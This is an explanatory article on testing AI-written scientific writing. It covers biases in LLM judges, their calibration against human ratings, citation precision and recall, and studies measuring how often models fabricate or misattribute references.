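The order in which a judge sees two texts can decide the winner. Li, Qin and Sheng gave Google's Gemini Pro (versions 1.0 and 1.5) the introductions and conclusions of articles from three leading information systems journals. They asked the model which of two articles was better, then asked again with the order reversed. The winner changed in many pairs.

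To estimate the error rate, Li, Qin and Sheng assumed that each pair has a truly better article and that the judge picks the wrong one with probability e, independently each time. The judge then contradicts itself with probability 2 × e × (1 − e). The value of e that best fitted the rankings was between 22% and 41%, depending on the type of article. At 41%, the judge would contradict itself on 48% of pairs.

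These error rates measure only how inconsistent the judge is, because no expert ranked the articles. A judge that always preferred the longer introduction would have an error rate of zero by this method. The estimates are therefore a reason to distrust Gemini's rankings, but even low estimates would not have shown that the rankings matched expert judgment.

A partial remedy is to ask the judge about each pair in both orders and count only the pairs in which the same text wins twice. Under the same assumptions, a judge with a 41% error rate would be right on 67% of the remaining pairs, up from 59%, and one with a 22% error rate would be right on 93%, up from 78%. The tester should still report how many pairs dropped out, since a judge whose choice changes with the order on half the pairs has probably found little difference between the texts.

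The choice of judge matters at least as much. In MedConclusion, Li and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to regrade some of the conclusions that GPT-5.4-mini had graded for similarity to the original authors' conclusions.

| Text written by | Grade from GPT-5.4-mini | Grade from Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 73.2 | 84.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.9 | 82.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.3 | 82.6 |

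Changing the judge moved each grade by about 11 points, while the three writers were less than two points apart. Grades from different studies can therefore be compared only if the studies used the same judge and prompt. The ranking was steadier, with GPT-5.4 first under both judges on all five measures, so Gemini 3 Flash did not favour its own text or that of the larger Gemini model. Neither judge's grades were compared with those of human readers.

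Li and colleagues cite earlier work that also found that judges favour longer answers. A tester can check for this by comparing the machine text's win rate when it is longer and when it is shorter. If the longer text nearly always wins, the judge is mostly rewarding length.

### Grades that bunch together

Many LLM judges give almost everything a good grade. On a scale from 1 to 10, Gemini gave the 246 articles an average of 8.3, and none scored below 6.0. Li, Qin and Sheng take this as a sign that the judge discriminates poorly. But top journals had accepted every article after peer review, so most of them may deserve an 8. The test would need to include weak articles to show that the judge can't tell good work from bad.

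Bunched scores do little harm if the judge still puts texts in the right order. By their formula, even the most pessimistic case they consider would hide only differences smaller than 0.17 points on the ten-point scale. Random variation is a bigger problem, since a text that gets 8.2 on one run and 8.6 on the next has moved by most of the typical difference between articles. A tester should grade the same texts several times and compare the variation between runs with the variation between articles.

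A judge can comment only on what it is shown. Li, Qin and Sheng collected 3,690 criticisms that Gemini wrote about the articles, and the most frequent complaint by far was a lack of empirical evidence. Gemini had read only the introductions and conclusions, so the evidence may have been in the sections it didn't see. The student raters gave the criticisms 3.1 out of 5 for insight.

The ablation study gives better evidence of poor discrimination, because its human grades do spread out. GPT-4.1-mini graded the plans on the same three criteria as the experts. The averages of the three grades were:

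| Plans written by | LLM judge | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 4.66 | 4.80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.68 | 4.11 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.65 | 4.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.39 | 3.86 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.39 | 3.28 |

The language model judge rated DeepSeek-R1's ablation study designs level with those of human experts, but human graders rated the experts' designs far higher. A tester relying only on the judge would have concluded that AI designs ablation studies as well as specialists do.

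Zhao and colleagues call automatic grading unreliable for this task, and a separate test on 1,800 graded plans found low correlations with the experts' grades. But their judge ranked whole models better than that verdict suggests. The rank correlation between the judge's and the experts' averages for the 18 models is about 0.82, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The largest disagreement is over Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the experts ranked sixth and the judge tied for last.

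Their main example of disagreement is also weaker than they say. They report that experts preferred GPT-4.1 to Qwen3-235B on every criterion, although the judge graded GPT-4.1 lower. But in their table, the experts and the judge both graded Qwen3 higher for importance and GPT-4.1 higher for faithfulness. The experts and the judge disagree only on soundness, where the two models' grades differ by at most 0.03 points. Averaging over hundreds of plans seems to remove much of the judge's error, but it can't correct a bias that lifts all machine text towards the human level.

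### What a 91.9% win rate means

In AcademicEval, the judge chose between each machine-written section and the published one. The table shows the percentage of times it chose the machine-written section, with zero-shot prompts.

| Model | Titles | Abstracts | Introductions | Related work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 45.7 | 12.0 | 34.6 | 55.9 |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 42.7 | 55.5 | 63.2 | 91.9 |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 63.2 | 77.0 | 79.3 | 91.2 |
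| Mixtral 8x7B | 43.1 | 70.0 | 61.5 | 65.6 |
| Hermes | 72.0 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 88.6 |

The judge preferred LLaMA-3's related-work sections to the published ones 91.9% of the time. With about 180 test papers, the margin of error is four points, so chance can't explain the result. Either a model from April 2024 wrote better sections than nearly all the researchers, or the judge was rewarding something other than good scholarship.

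Some of the evidence supports the judge. It rejected 88% of Gemma's abstracts and more than half of LLaMA-3's titles, so it does not simply prefer machine-written text. Many authors also write their related-work section in a hurry, and a model told to group earlier studies and explain their strengths and weaknesses may well produce a better-organised one.

LLaMA-3 could read only about 8,000 tokens at a time, and the material for a related-work section averaged about 34,000. Zhang and colleagues cut the input to fit, so the model wrote its sections after reading at most a quarter of the paper and the abstracts it was supposed to discuss. Qwen could read nearly all of the material but won 91.2% of the time, slightly less often than LLaMA-3. Qwen did score higher on overlap metrics, with a BERTScore of 58.5 against LLaMA-3's 56.2. The judge did not favor the model that had read more of the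 literature, which makes it a poor judge of related work.

Even Gemma, a small model with the same 8,000-token limit, won more than half of its related-work comparisons. The instructions may have helped the models by asking them to explain the advantages of the new paper's approach, which fits the judge's criteria of novelty and feasibility. The published sections were written without those instructions. A program had also extracted them from PDFs, probably with some damage, while the models' text was clean. I think the 91.9% mostly measures how tidy the prose was.

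The judge and ROUGE-L also disagreed about abstracts. Hermes had the highest ROUGE-L score, 26.1, but Qwen, which scored 24.3, won far more often. When Hermes also received two example papers, its ROUGE-L and BERTScore both rose by about half a point, while its win rate fell from 61.1% to 41.2%. Zhang and colleagues say the judge captures higher-level quality that overlap scores miss. That may be true, but the disagreement alone can't show which measure is right.

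One of their findings about titles may be a printing error. Mixtral's win rate rises from 45.6% with examples from random papers to 62.7% with examples from co-authors' papers, and they suggest that the related examples helped. Hermes's win rate falls from 62.5% to 45.4% in the same two rows. This is almost the exact reverse, which suggests that someone swapped the two models' figures in one row.

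A few extra tests would separate quality from bias:

- Have another model reword the published sections without changing their content, then run the judge again. If the published sections start winning, the judge was responding to style.
- Credit three cited papers with results they never reported in each machine-written section. If the win rate hardly falls, the judge isn't checking the content.
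- Ask specialists to choose in 50 of the pairs without knowing the source.

### When the judge and the formulas agree with each other

SciIG is one of the few studies of scientific writing to grade the same texts using people, an LLM judge and formulas. Garg and colleagues compared the three kinds of grades on about 80 introductions using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 0 if two rankings are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

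| Criterion | People and judge | People and formula | Judge and formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| Consistency with the published introduction | 0.05 | −0.10 | 0.45 |
| Coverage | −0.15 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Citations | 0.20 | 0.06 | −0.19 |
| Fluency | 0.04 | −0.05 | 0.34 |

With 80 texts, unrelated measures would often produce correlations of up to about 0.22 in either direction. None of the correlations with people is larger than 0.20, so there is no clear sign that either automatic method tracks the human ratings.

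The judge and the formulas agree moderately on four of the five criteria, and Garg and colleagues say this supports using the judge as an automatic substitute on those criteria. But the judge is supposed to stand in for a human reader, and the formulas don't match human readers, so agreement with them doesn't support using the judge. The judge and the formulas may both be responding to the same surface feature, such as how many phrases from the abstract reappear in the introduction.

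The faithfulness formula is crude. A program extracts five key phrases from the generated introduction. After trimming word endings, it counts how many exactly match the five key phrases from the title and abstract. Only six scores are possible, from 0 to 5 matches, and an introduction could get the top score even if all its results were made up.

The human grades have weaknesses too, and these lower the correlations. Most grades were high, which leaves little variation for a judge to match. Each rater also saw different papers, so one person's strictness looks like a difference between texts. With only one rater per paper, we can't tell how closely a second rater would have agreed. If two raters' grades had correlated at 0.4, a perfect judge's correlation with the grades could have reached no more than √0.4, or about 0.63.

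Noise of that size would not reduce a good judge's correlation to 0.03, so either GPT-4o was a poor judge of these introductions or the human grades were close to random. Having two people grade each paper would have shown which. The human raters also preferred few-shot introductions on every criterion, while GPT-4o graded them slightly lower on faithfulness, so the choice of measure could change a study's conclusion.

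### Calibrating a judge on human ratings

An LLM judge can still save a great deal of work if the tester first measures its errors on texts that people have rated. The procedure for choices between two texts is:

1. Have specialists choose in at least 100 pairs of the same kind as those in the full test, with two specialists on a subset.
2. Run the judge on the same pairs in both orders, with the exact prompt for the full test.
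3. Compare the judge's agreement with the specialists to their agreement with each other, using kappa for both.
4. Count how often the judge picks the machine text when people did (call this share a) and how often it does so when people picked the published text (call this f).
5. Correct the judge's win rate w on the full test with the formula (w − f) / (a − f).

Suppose the judge picks the machine text in 85% of the pairs where people picked it, and in 25% of the pairs where they didn't. If the judge picks the machine text in 60% of pairs on the full test, the corrected rate is (0.60 − 0.25) / (0.85 − 0.25), or 58%, so the judge's overall rate was nearly right.

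Suppose that AcademicEval's judge picked the machine text in 96% of the pairs where people preferred it, and in 40 of the 50 pairs where people preferred the published text. The formula would then correct the judge's 91.9% to (0.919 − 0.80) / (0.96 − 0.80), or 74%. If the judge had been wrong in 42 of the 50 pairs, the result would be 66%. These error rates are invented, but they show that the formula can't reliably correct a judge that nearly always picks the same side, because a difference of two pairs would change the result by eight points.

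A calibrated judge is most useful for comparing models across hundreds of papers, as the ranking of the 18 ablation planners suggests. It can also find the worst drafts in a large batch so that people can read those first, or show whether a new prompt has made a system much worse. For a single paper, the error rates above are far too high to accept or reject a draft based on the judge alone. A claim that a model writes as well as people also requires human readers to confirm that particular comparison.

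A calibration holds only for the version of the judge and the kind of text it was done on. Google withdrew Gemini Pro 1.0 in April 2025, so nobody can rerun the part of Li, Qin and Sheng's study that used it. A tester who keeps the pairs that specialists rated can measure a replacement judge's errors within a day, without asking the specialists again.

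## Testing introductions, related work and references

An introduction has to convince readers that a study was worth doing. Swales splits this job into three moves: establishing a territory, naming a gap in it, and placing the new study in that gap. This makes his account more helpful than an overlap metric or a judge's overall grade, neither of which shows which part of the argument fails.

Take the invented study of 412 night-shift nurses. Its introduction might describe research on fatigue and medication errors, point out that nobody had followed napping nurses for a year, and then present the year-long study. A model can fail at any of these moves while the prose stays smooth, so a tester should check each one:

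- **Territory:** Does each cited paper exist, and did it report what the sentence says?
- **Gap:** Do the cited papers leave this question open, and is it the question the study answers?
- **Contribution:** Does the description match the paper's methods and results, at the same strength?

The human grades in SciIG suggest that fluency is easier for models than citing correctly or summarizing contributions. Zero-shot GPT-4o and LLaMA 4 Maverick scored 4.55 and 4.30 out of 5 for the flow of ideas. Both models got their two lowest grades for using citations in the right context (3.60 and 3.40) and for summarizing the paper's contributions (3.74 and 3.30). The sample was only 20 papers, but the same raters graded all the criteria, so a difference of about a point is probably real.

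### Citation precision and recall

The usual formulas compare the model's citations with the ones the authors chose:

- citation precision = citations in the model's text that are on the authors' list / all citations in the model's text
- citation recall = citations on the authors' list that the model's text uses / all citations on the authors' list

Suppose the authors cite 15 papers and the model cites nine, eight of which are on the authors' list. Precision is 8/9, or 0.89, and recall is 8/15, or 0.53.

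If the model cites one of those eight papers for a result the paper never reported, the scores stay the same, because the formulas depend only on which papers appear. The ninth paper counts as an error even if it is an excellent choice that the authors overlooked. Recall also weights all papers equally, so leaving out seven minor papers lowers it as much as leaving out the seven that founded the field.

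SciIG's version is even looser, because Garg and colleagues match citations by strings such as "Li et al., 2022" and ignore titles. In machine learning, that string could refer to many papers, so a model that invented a matching paper would get full credit if the authors had cited any other paper that matches it.

The wording of the prompt also affects the scores. On the 800 NAACL papers, the five models' precision ranged from 0.88 to 0.94. LLaMA's precision rose from 0.84 with the shortest prompt to 0.94 with the most detailed one, while its recall fell from 0.63 to 0.56. The detailed prompt forbade citations outside the supplied list and required exactly four paragraphs of 100 to 150 words, which leaves limited room for the 13 papers that an average NAACL introduction cites. If two models are tested with different prompts, the difference in their scores may come from the prompts.

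### Supplying the cited papers

Garg and colleagues ran LLaMA 4 Maverick on the NAACL papers with three sets of inputs and the detailed prompt.

| Input | Citation precision | Citation recall | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.832 |
| Title and abstract | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.841 |
| Title, abstract and cited papers | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.845 |

With only the title and abstract, a recall of 0.12 means the model named one or two of the 13 papers the authors cited. A precision of 0.36 then implies four or five citations per introduction, about three of which the authors didn't cite. We can't tell from the scores whether those three are invented or sensible alternatives. When the model is given the cited papers, it makes about eight citations per introduction, nearly all of them to those papers.

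Much of that jump is automatic, because the model was given the same papers it was scored against. Garg and colleagues acknowledge this, and use the comparison to measure how much the formula lowers the score for any departure from the authors' choices. A precision of 0.94 shows only that the model followed the instruction to cite the papers it received.

A shorter prompt gave a very different result for the same model. With the title and abstract as input, precision was 0.02 and recall was below 0.01. That prompt does not specify a citation format, and the model may have cited almost nothing. Testers should report the average number of citations per text alongside the two scores.

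When the input is the title and abstract, all five of GPT-4o's grades for these introductions are identical to four decimal places under the two prompts, although citation precision differs by a factor of 20. Someone almost certainly copied one column into the other.

### Details that the input does not contain

Garg and colleagues also looked closely at the introductions for one NAACL paper, on using language models to generate keyphrases. The readers found the introductions by LLaMA and GPT-4o faithful to the input and praised their flow. The published introduction poses three research questions, but none of the models' versions included them, because the title, abstract and cited papers do not mention them.

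The machine versions also lacked a proper list of contributions and ended with something closer to a conclusion. The prompt probably caused some of this by requiring a final paragraph on the study's significance and potential impact.

The team then gave GPT-5.1 the whole paper except the introduction. It recovered the three research questions, summarized the method accurately and included the main findings. The test used only one paper, and the team changed both the model and the input, so either change may explain the better prose. The recovered research questions are more clearly due to the fuller input, since a model can hardly guess them from an abstract.

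Garg and colleagues keep the restricted input partly because authors would not usually have their methods and results when they write an introduction. That is a weak reason, since many authors write the introduction last. The restricted test underestimates what a model can do for an author who has a finished draft. To test that case, a tester should supply the full paper and check that the model hasn't copied from a contributions list elsewhere in it.

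### Describing earlier work

Related-work sections and literature reviews depend even more on choosing and describing other people's papers. One way to score them is to list the main points of a human-written review and count how many the machine version contains. *Large Language Models for Automated Literature Review* (Tang, Duan and Cai, 2025) did this with 1,105 articles from Annual Reviews, whose journals publish reviews by invited experts. Given an article's title, keywords and abstract, each model wrote a review of about 1,000 words with ten citations. GPT-4 extracted ten key points from the published article, and GPT-4o checked whether the machine version supported each one.

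Claude 3.5 Sonnet covered 62% of the key points and Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model, covered 29%. Their ROUGE-1 scores were almost equal, at 28.6% and 28.1%, so word overlap did not reflect this large difference. However, the 62% partly measures how well the model condensed the abstract it was given. Scoring the abstract alone on the same key points would show how much the model added.

Al Kalbani and colleagues gave three tools all 102 articles on the Spanish plume, so the tools did not have to find the papers themselves. The published review had classed 18 of the articles as substantial, meaning that the plume is important to their argument, and 84 as mentioning it in passing. This allows a fairer measure of recall, which counts only the papers a specialist considers important.

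| Tool | Articles cited | Substantial articles cited (of 18) | Substantial share of citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 79 | 18 | 23% |
| NotebookLM | 41 | 16 | 39% |
| Codex | 27 | 13 | 48% |

Claude Code cited all the important papers, but only by citing most of the collection. Two experts graded the texts without knowing which tool had written each one. The lead author of the published review put Claude Code first, and the other expert put Codex slightly ahead. Both experts graded every tool higher for accuracy than for insight.

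In a separate task, the tools had to classify how each article used the term. All three identified the 18 articles that used it substantially, but they also labelled between 40% and 79% of the passing mentions as substantial. A related-work section with this error would describe a paper that mentions a topic once as a study of that topic. This kind of overstatement also matters when a model judges whether a question is open.

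Checking the sources would not reveal some of the errors. One synthesis described the plume as warm, moist air, but the original definition says warm and dry. Several of the 102 articles make the same mistake, so only someone who knew the field would have caught it.

### Three errors and how to check for them

A reference can be wrong in three ways, and each needs a different check. Most articles have a DOI, a permanent identifier that links to the publisher's page, and it helps with the first two.

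| Error | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The paper does not exist | NotebookLM listed an article that nobody had published, with a DOI belonging to an unrelated paper | Search for the title in at least two databases and on the publisher's site, then open the DOI and compare titles |
| The details are wrong | Two AI search reports attached wrong titles to real articles | Fetch the official record by DOI and compare it field by field |
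| The paper does not support the claim | Authors cited a survey of focus-group studies as recommending a number of groups, which it never did | Find the relevant passage in the full text and compare it with the citing sentence |

The first two examples come from Al Kalbani and colleagues, and the third comes from *How Are Citations Wrong?* by Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026). The survey's authors later examined 205 articles that cited it and found that 50.7% presented its description of common practice as advice.

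In the worked example, the model's nine citations had a precision of 0.89. Suppose all nine papers exist, one entry has the wrong year, and two other papers don't support the sentences that cite them. The rates are then 9/9 for existence, 8/9 for correct details and 7/9 for supported claims, and six of the nine citations have no errors. An author can use these rates to decide what to fix, but citation precision alone isn't enough for that.

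### References written from memory

Tang and colleagues also measured how often models invent references in different disciplines. Besides writing reviews, the models had to list the ten most relevant studies for each article, given its title and keywords but no search tool. A program searched Semantic Scholar for each reference and counted it as real if the title matched by at least 80% and one other detail was right, or if the title was wrong but three other details matched.

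| Model | Real references, list only | Real references, within a written review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 51% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 12% | 29% |

When asked for a list of references, even the best of these 2024 models failed to produce a recognizable paper about half the time. GPT-4o did far better when it cited papers while writing, and Tang and colleagues suggest that this is because the text and the references constrain each other. That may be right, but the models received the article's abstract only for the writing task, which may also have helped.

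The rule for counting a reference as real is lenient, since a correct title and year are enough even if every author is wrong. A reference with an invented title can also pass if its journal, year and volume are correct, because these count as three separate details even though every article in a volume shares them. Three people checked 100 references by hand, and the program agreed with their majority verdict on 86, so differences of a few points between models mean little.

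These studies define precision and recall differently. Tang and colleagues use "precision" for the share of the model's references that are real and "recall" for the share of its ten references that appear in the published article. SciIG calls the second measure precision. True recall, the share of the article's references that the model lists, could hardly reach Tang and colleagues' best figure of 32%, because ten references can be only a small part of a long review's list.

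Of the references Claude listed, 62% were real in mathematics, 58% in biology and 44% in chemistry. The mathematics papers it named correctly were also the most cited, with an average of 1,984 citations, and Tang and colleagues suggest that models remember famous papers better. For Claude, they report a correlation of 0.40 between citations and accuracy, but with only six disciplines, unrelated numbers would often produce one that large.

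Models released in 2026 still fabricate references when they cite from memory. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) found fabrications in 10.2% to 98.4% of responses, depending on the model. The five models from 2026 fabricated references in 35.3% of their responses and got every detail right in 31.8%.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, but it declined to answer about half the time. If its 10.2% is a share of all responses, including refusals, about 20% of the answers it gave were fabricated. Refusing is much better than inventing a paper, but testers should report refusals separately, because otherwise a model that rarely answers will look more knowledgeable than it is.

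The number of references matters for the same reason. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) gave ten models identical prompts and found that they invented between 11.4% (GPT-5-mini) and 56.8% (Claude Haiku 4.5) of their references. The two GPT-5 models had the lowest rates, but they also wrote fewer references, about 3,300 and 3,600, compared with 5,400 to 9,100 for the others. Reasoning effort also matters. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) compared low and high effort on 1,000 papers, with 20 references for each, and found that references were easier to verify at the higher setting.

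### Invented references in accepted papers

Some of these invented references get past reviewers. The detection company GPTZero scanned 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and its staff checked what the program flagged. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that they found 100 invented citations in 53 papers, about 1% of the total, although three to five experts had reviewed each paper. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) examined 17,842 papers from three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025 and found invented references in about 300, or 1.7%.

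Invented references are becoming more common in biomedicine. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University led a study of about 2.5 million papers and discussed it with the Chinese journalist Lin (2026) in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*. The study found about four invented references per 10,000 papers in 2023 and 56.9 in early 2026. Journals had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4% of the affected papers. Topaz began the study after a chatbot added an invented reference while polishing one of his commentaries. He missed it when he checked the citations, but the journal's editor caught it.

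*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) conservatively estimates that there were 146,932 invented citations across arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central in 2025. These citations were especially common in papers by small and early-career teams.

Finding such references automatically is hard because they are rare. Topaz's papers average 50 references, so 10,000 papers contain about 500,000, of which about 57 are invented. A checker that wrongly flags one real reference in 1,000 would raise about 500 false alarms. Even if it caught every invented reference, only about one flag in ten would be correct.

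For this reason, the conference study used a program only to find candidates by matching titles against a database, then checked each one by hand. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, counts a reference as invented only when it contains details that are verifiably made up. If a reference lacks authors or a venue but the rest is right, the study counts it as incomplete.

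A reference with a working DOI can still be fabricated. Tech.co's *Study: ChatGPT Fabricates References More Than Half the Time* describes a test at Deakin University in which ChatGPT supplied DOIs for most of the references it invented, and 64% of those DOIs led to real papers on unrelated topics.

### References written with web search

Search largely stops the strongest recent tools from inventing references. Al Kalbani and colleagues found no invented references in the five searches they scored, which used GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026), five of seven research agents invented none, including those based on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. But even the best agent missed about half of the 19 papers that experts had selected, so a reference list with no invented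 papers can still be badly incomplete.

Models still often get the details of references wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of 931 papers and asked for a complete reference entry, with web search on. The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the entries were fully correct.

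If errors fell at random over the eight or so fields in each entry, about 23% of entries would be perfect (0.836 to the power of 8.2). The real figure is higher because errors cluster. Some entries have the wrong author, title and venue, which means the model has described a different paper, while in others only a page number or volume is wrong.

Accuracy was 27.7 points lower for recent papers than for famous ones, and Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that the models rely on memory even when they can search. Recent papers are also harder to find, since search engines take time to index them, so the drop can't be due to memory alone.

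Models make fewer errors in references when a database supplies the details. When the team's program fetched the official record and the model then revised its entry, the share of entirely correct entries rose to 78.3%. The revision introduced errors into only 0.8% of the fields that had been correct, compared with 4.8% when search and correction were a single step.

Web addresses need their own check, because a dead link may once have worked. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, looked up dead links in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and counted an address as invented if the archive had no copy.

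For OpenAI's research agent, 10.1% of links were dead, and 3.5% were dead with no archived copy. For Google's, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 18.5% and 13.3%. The archive is incomplete, so some addresses counted as invented may have existed. When newer models could run the check themselves and replace bad links, dead links fell below 1% for all three models tested, although paywalls and blocked requests left 10% to 20% of addresses unresolved.

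### Real papers that do not support the claim

Checking only that references exist can make a reference list look much better than it is. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested AI agents on unsolved biomedical questions and found that almost every citation led to a real paper, but 15.9% of those papers did not support the claim they were cited for. A language model judged this from the title and abstract alone, so it may have missed support elsewhere in the paper, and the true rate could be lower.

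Al Kalbani and colleagues cite an earlier study by Wu and colleagues in which about 30% of GPT-4o's statements lacked support from their sources, even with web search. Between 50% and 90% of responses from the seven models in that study contained some unsupported material. As with summaries, the rate looks far worse per text than per claim, and testers should report both.

Human authors make these errors too. Liu and colleagues cite a review of quotation errors in medical journals that found major errors in 11.9% of citations and errors of any kind in 25.4%. The agents' 15.9% comes from different material and a different method, so it doesn't show that agents are worse than people. A tester should therefore check some human-written citations in the same way before calling a model's error rate high.

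Checking citations against their sources is slow, so Liu and colleagues tested whether language models could do it. Of their 1,453 citations, 504 are correct and the rest have errors of nine types, such as a changed number, a reversed finding or a claim broader than the source. The team gave eight models each citing sentence with the matching passage and asked them to name any error. Averaged over the ten labels, F1 was 59% for GPT-6.1-sol and 47% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The models recognized passages with no relevant statement almost perfectly, but their F1 was only 28% to 53% for overgeneralized claims and 19% to 43% for partly supported ones.

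The paper also reports averages above 91% for simply separating correct from incorrect citations, but these can't be right. Claude's F1 for correct citations was 0.78, so even with a perfect score on the incorrect ones, its average would be 0.89, not the reported 0.918. The detailed results suggest that the models got this decision wrong for roughly 10% to 15% of citations.

The models sometimes missed a planted error because they silently corrected it before judging the sentence. They also had an advantage over a working checker because they were given the right passage. In practice, a checker must search for it in the full text, which may be behind a paywall.

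Tools such as Samsonau's *sciwrite-lint* (2026) check in order whether a cited paper exists, whether its details are correct, whether a journal has retracted it, and whether it supports the claim. When a checker can reach only the abstract, the tester should record the claim as unchecked unless the abstract settles it. Otherwise, the results would either hide that the claim wasn't checked or penalize the model because the paper is behind a paywall.

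## Comparing zero-shot, few-shot and fine-tuned models

How well a model cites and argues also depends on its prompt. SciIG's readers graded zero-shot GPT-4o's introductions at least as high as zero-shot LLaMA 4 Maverick's on all ten criteria. With three published introductions in its prompt, LLaMA scored higher than zero-shot GPT-4o on all ten. Garg and colleagues did not give GPT-4o any examples, so their grades can't show which model writes better introductions.

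### What examples can teach

An example shows a model what the finished text should look like, including its length, its layout, where the citations go and whether it ends with a list of contributions.

In one task from *MASSW* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 1,020 computer science papers, GPT-4 read a summary of earlier research and had to guess the key idea of the paper that followed. For a paper about "co-space" applications, which combine physical and virtual spaces, GPT-4 wrote a list of several ideas with headings when it had no examples. With two worked examples, it wrote one short paragraph, like the reference text.

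The content was no better. GPT-4 proposed a mixed-reality interface, whereas the paper introduced the concept of co-space applications and argued that database researchers could contribute to them. Across the whole test, the examples doubled GPT-4's ROUGE-1 score on this task, from 0.134 to 0.269. Its score on BLEURT, a metric trained on human ratings to compare meaning, fell slightly, from 0.435 to 0.421.

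Few-shot examples cannot supply facts about the paper being introduced, because they come from other studies, and they can lead the model to add false claims. Machine-learning introductions often end with a claim that the new method beats earlier ones, and so does LLaMA's three-shot introduction for the keyphrase paper in SciIG. A tester should check whether such a claim comes from the abstract or only imitates the examples.

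The risk that a model credits the test paper with another study's result is greater in AcademicEval, where each example includes the full text of another paper. Zhang and colleagues tell the model to look in the examples for information related to the test paper. In one version of the test, a search program first picks out relevant passages, and the prompt labels all of them as the test paper's content, even those from an example.

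Personal style is harder to teach than format. In *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer*, Popp, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B, a small model, write abstracts in the style of particular authors, using an outline of the paper and three of the author's other abstracts. A program then guessed who had written each abstract. It was right for 53.2% of the real abstracts and 31.0% of those the model wrote without any information about the author, compared with about 0.5% for random guessing. The 31.0% is well above chance because authors tend to return to the same topics.

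A style score needs a zero-shot baseline. After fine-tuning, the score reached 49.8%, which was 85% of the possible gain from 31.0% to 53.2%, but the abstracts became less fluent. The fine-tuned model also had the three abstracts in its prompt. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) found that models still struggled to imitate everyday authors' styles when given samples of their writing.

### What to hold constant

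A comparison of prompts or models is fair only if nothing else changes.

| Keep the same | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Instructions | AcademicEval's few-shot prompts contain an extra instruction as well as examples, so either could cause a difference |
| Information about the test paper | Long examples can push part of the paper past the model's input limit |
| Temperature and number of drafts | A difference between two prompts may be a difference between two random drafts |
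| Output length | A longer text has room for more of the authors' words and citations |
| Scoring | Removing phrases like "here is the title" from only one model's output raises its score |
| Source of the examples | An example taken from the test set gives away an answer |

Garg and colleagues generated every introduction at a temperature of 0.7 with a fixed seed, the number that starts the random choices. They argue that any differences therefore come from the model or prompt, not chance. But a fixed seed only makes a run repeatable. A different prompt still produces a different random draft, so measuring how much the scores vary by chance requires several drafts per paper. This variation matters little for an average over 800 papers but could matter for the 20 that people graded.

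Few-shot results also vary with the choice of examples. In MASSW, every test paper came with the same two examples, so the result depends heavily on those two papers. Garg and colleagues chose examples at random from 54 spare NAACL papers and 52 spare ICLR papers, which reduces the effect of any one bad example. A tester who uses fixed examples should repeat the test with a second set.

Comparisons also need to track how many answers are missing. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) tested models on questions about dates and times. The models accessed through companies' servers returned 478 of 500 answers with two examples in the prompt, 456 with four and 412 with eight. The researchers counted missing answers as wrong, so a model that got 60% of its returned answers right every time would appear to fall from 57% accuracy with two examples to 49% with eight.

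### Three results that seem to disagree

MASSW, AcademicEval and SciIG each compared prompts with and without examples on writing tasks. The table shows a few typical results.

| Test | Model | Measure | No examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASSW, titles | GPT-4 | BLEU | 0.049 | 0.081 (two) |
| MASSW, titles | GPT-4 | ROUGE-1 | 0.401 | 0.436 (two) |
| MASSW, titles | Mixtral 8x7B | ROUGE-1 | 0.287 | 0.427 (two) |
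| AcademicEval, titles | Qwen 1.5 72B | BERTScore | 73.9 | 73.0 (two) |
| AcademicEval, introductions | Qwen 1.5 72B | Judge's win rate | 79.3% | 70.3% (two) |
| SciIG, introductions | LLaMA 4 Maverick | ROUGE-1 | 0.440 | 0.446 (three) |
| SciIG, introductions | LLaMA 4 Maverick | Readers' grade for citation use | 3.40 | 4.20 (three) |
| SciIG, introductions | LLaMA 4 Maverick | Judge's citation score | 0.805 | 0.782 (three) |

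BLEU measures overlap by counting shared sequences of up to four words, and it penalizes short texts. GPT-4's BLEU score rose by 65% and its ROUGE-1 score by only 9% for the same titles. Long shared sequences are rare in titles, so a few more of them raise BLEU by a large percentage.

A change in title length could explain most of the gain. Suppose published titles have 10 words, the model's titles have 12, and each pair shares 4.4 words on average. ROUGE-1 is then 2 × 4.4 / (12 + 10), or 0.40. If examples teach the model to write 10-word titles with the same overlap, the score rises to 0.44. Mixtral gained far more than GPT-4, probably because it was worse at producing a plain title without examples.

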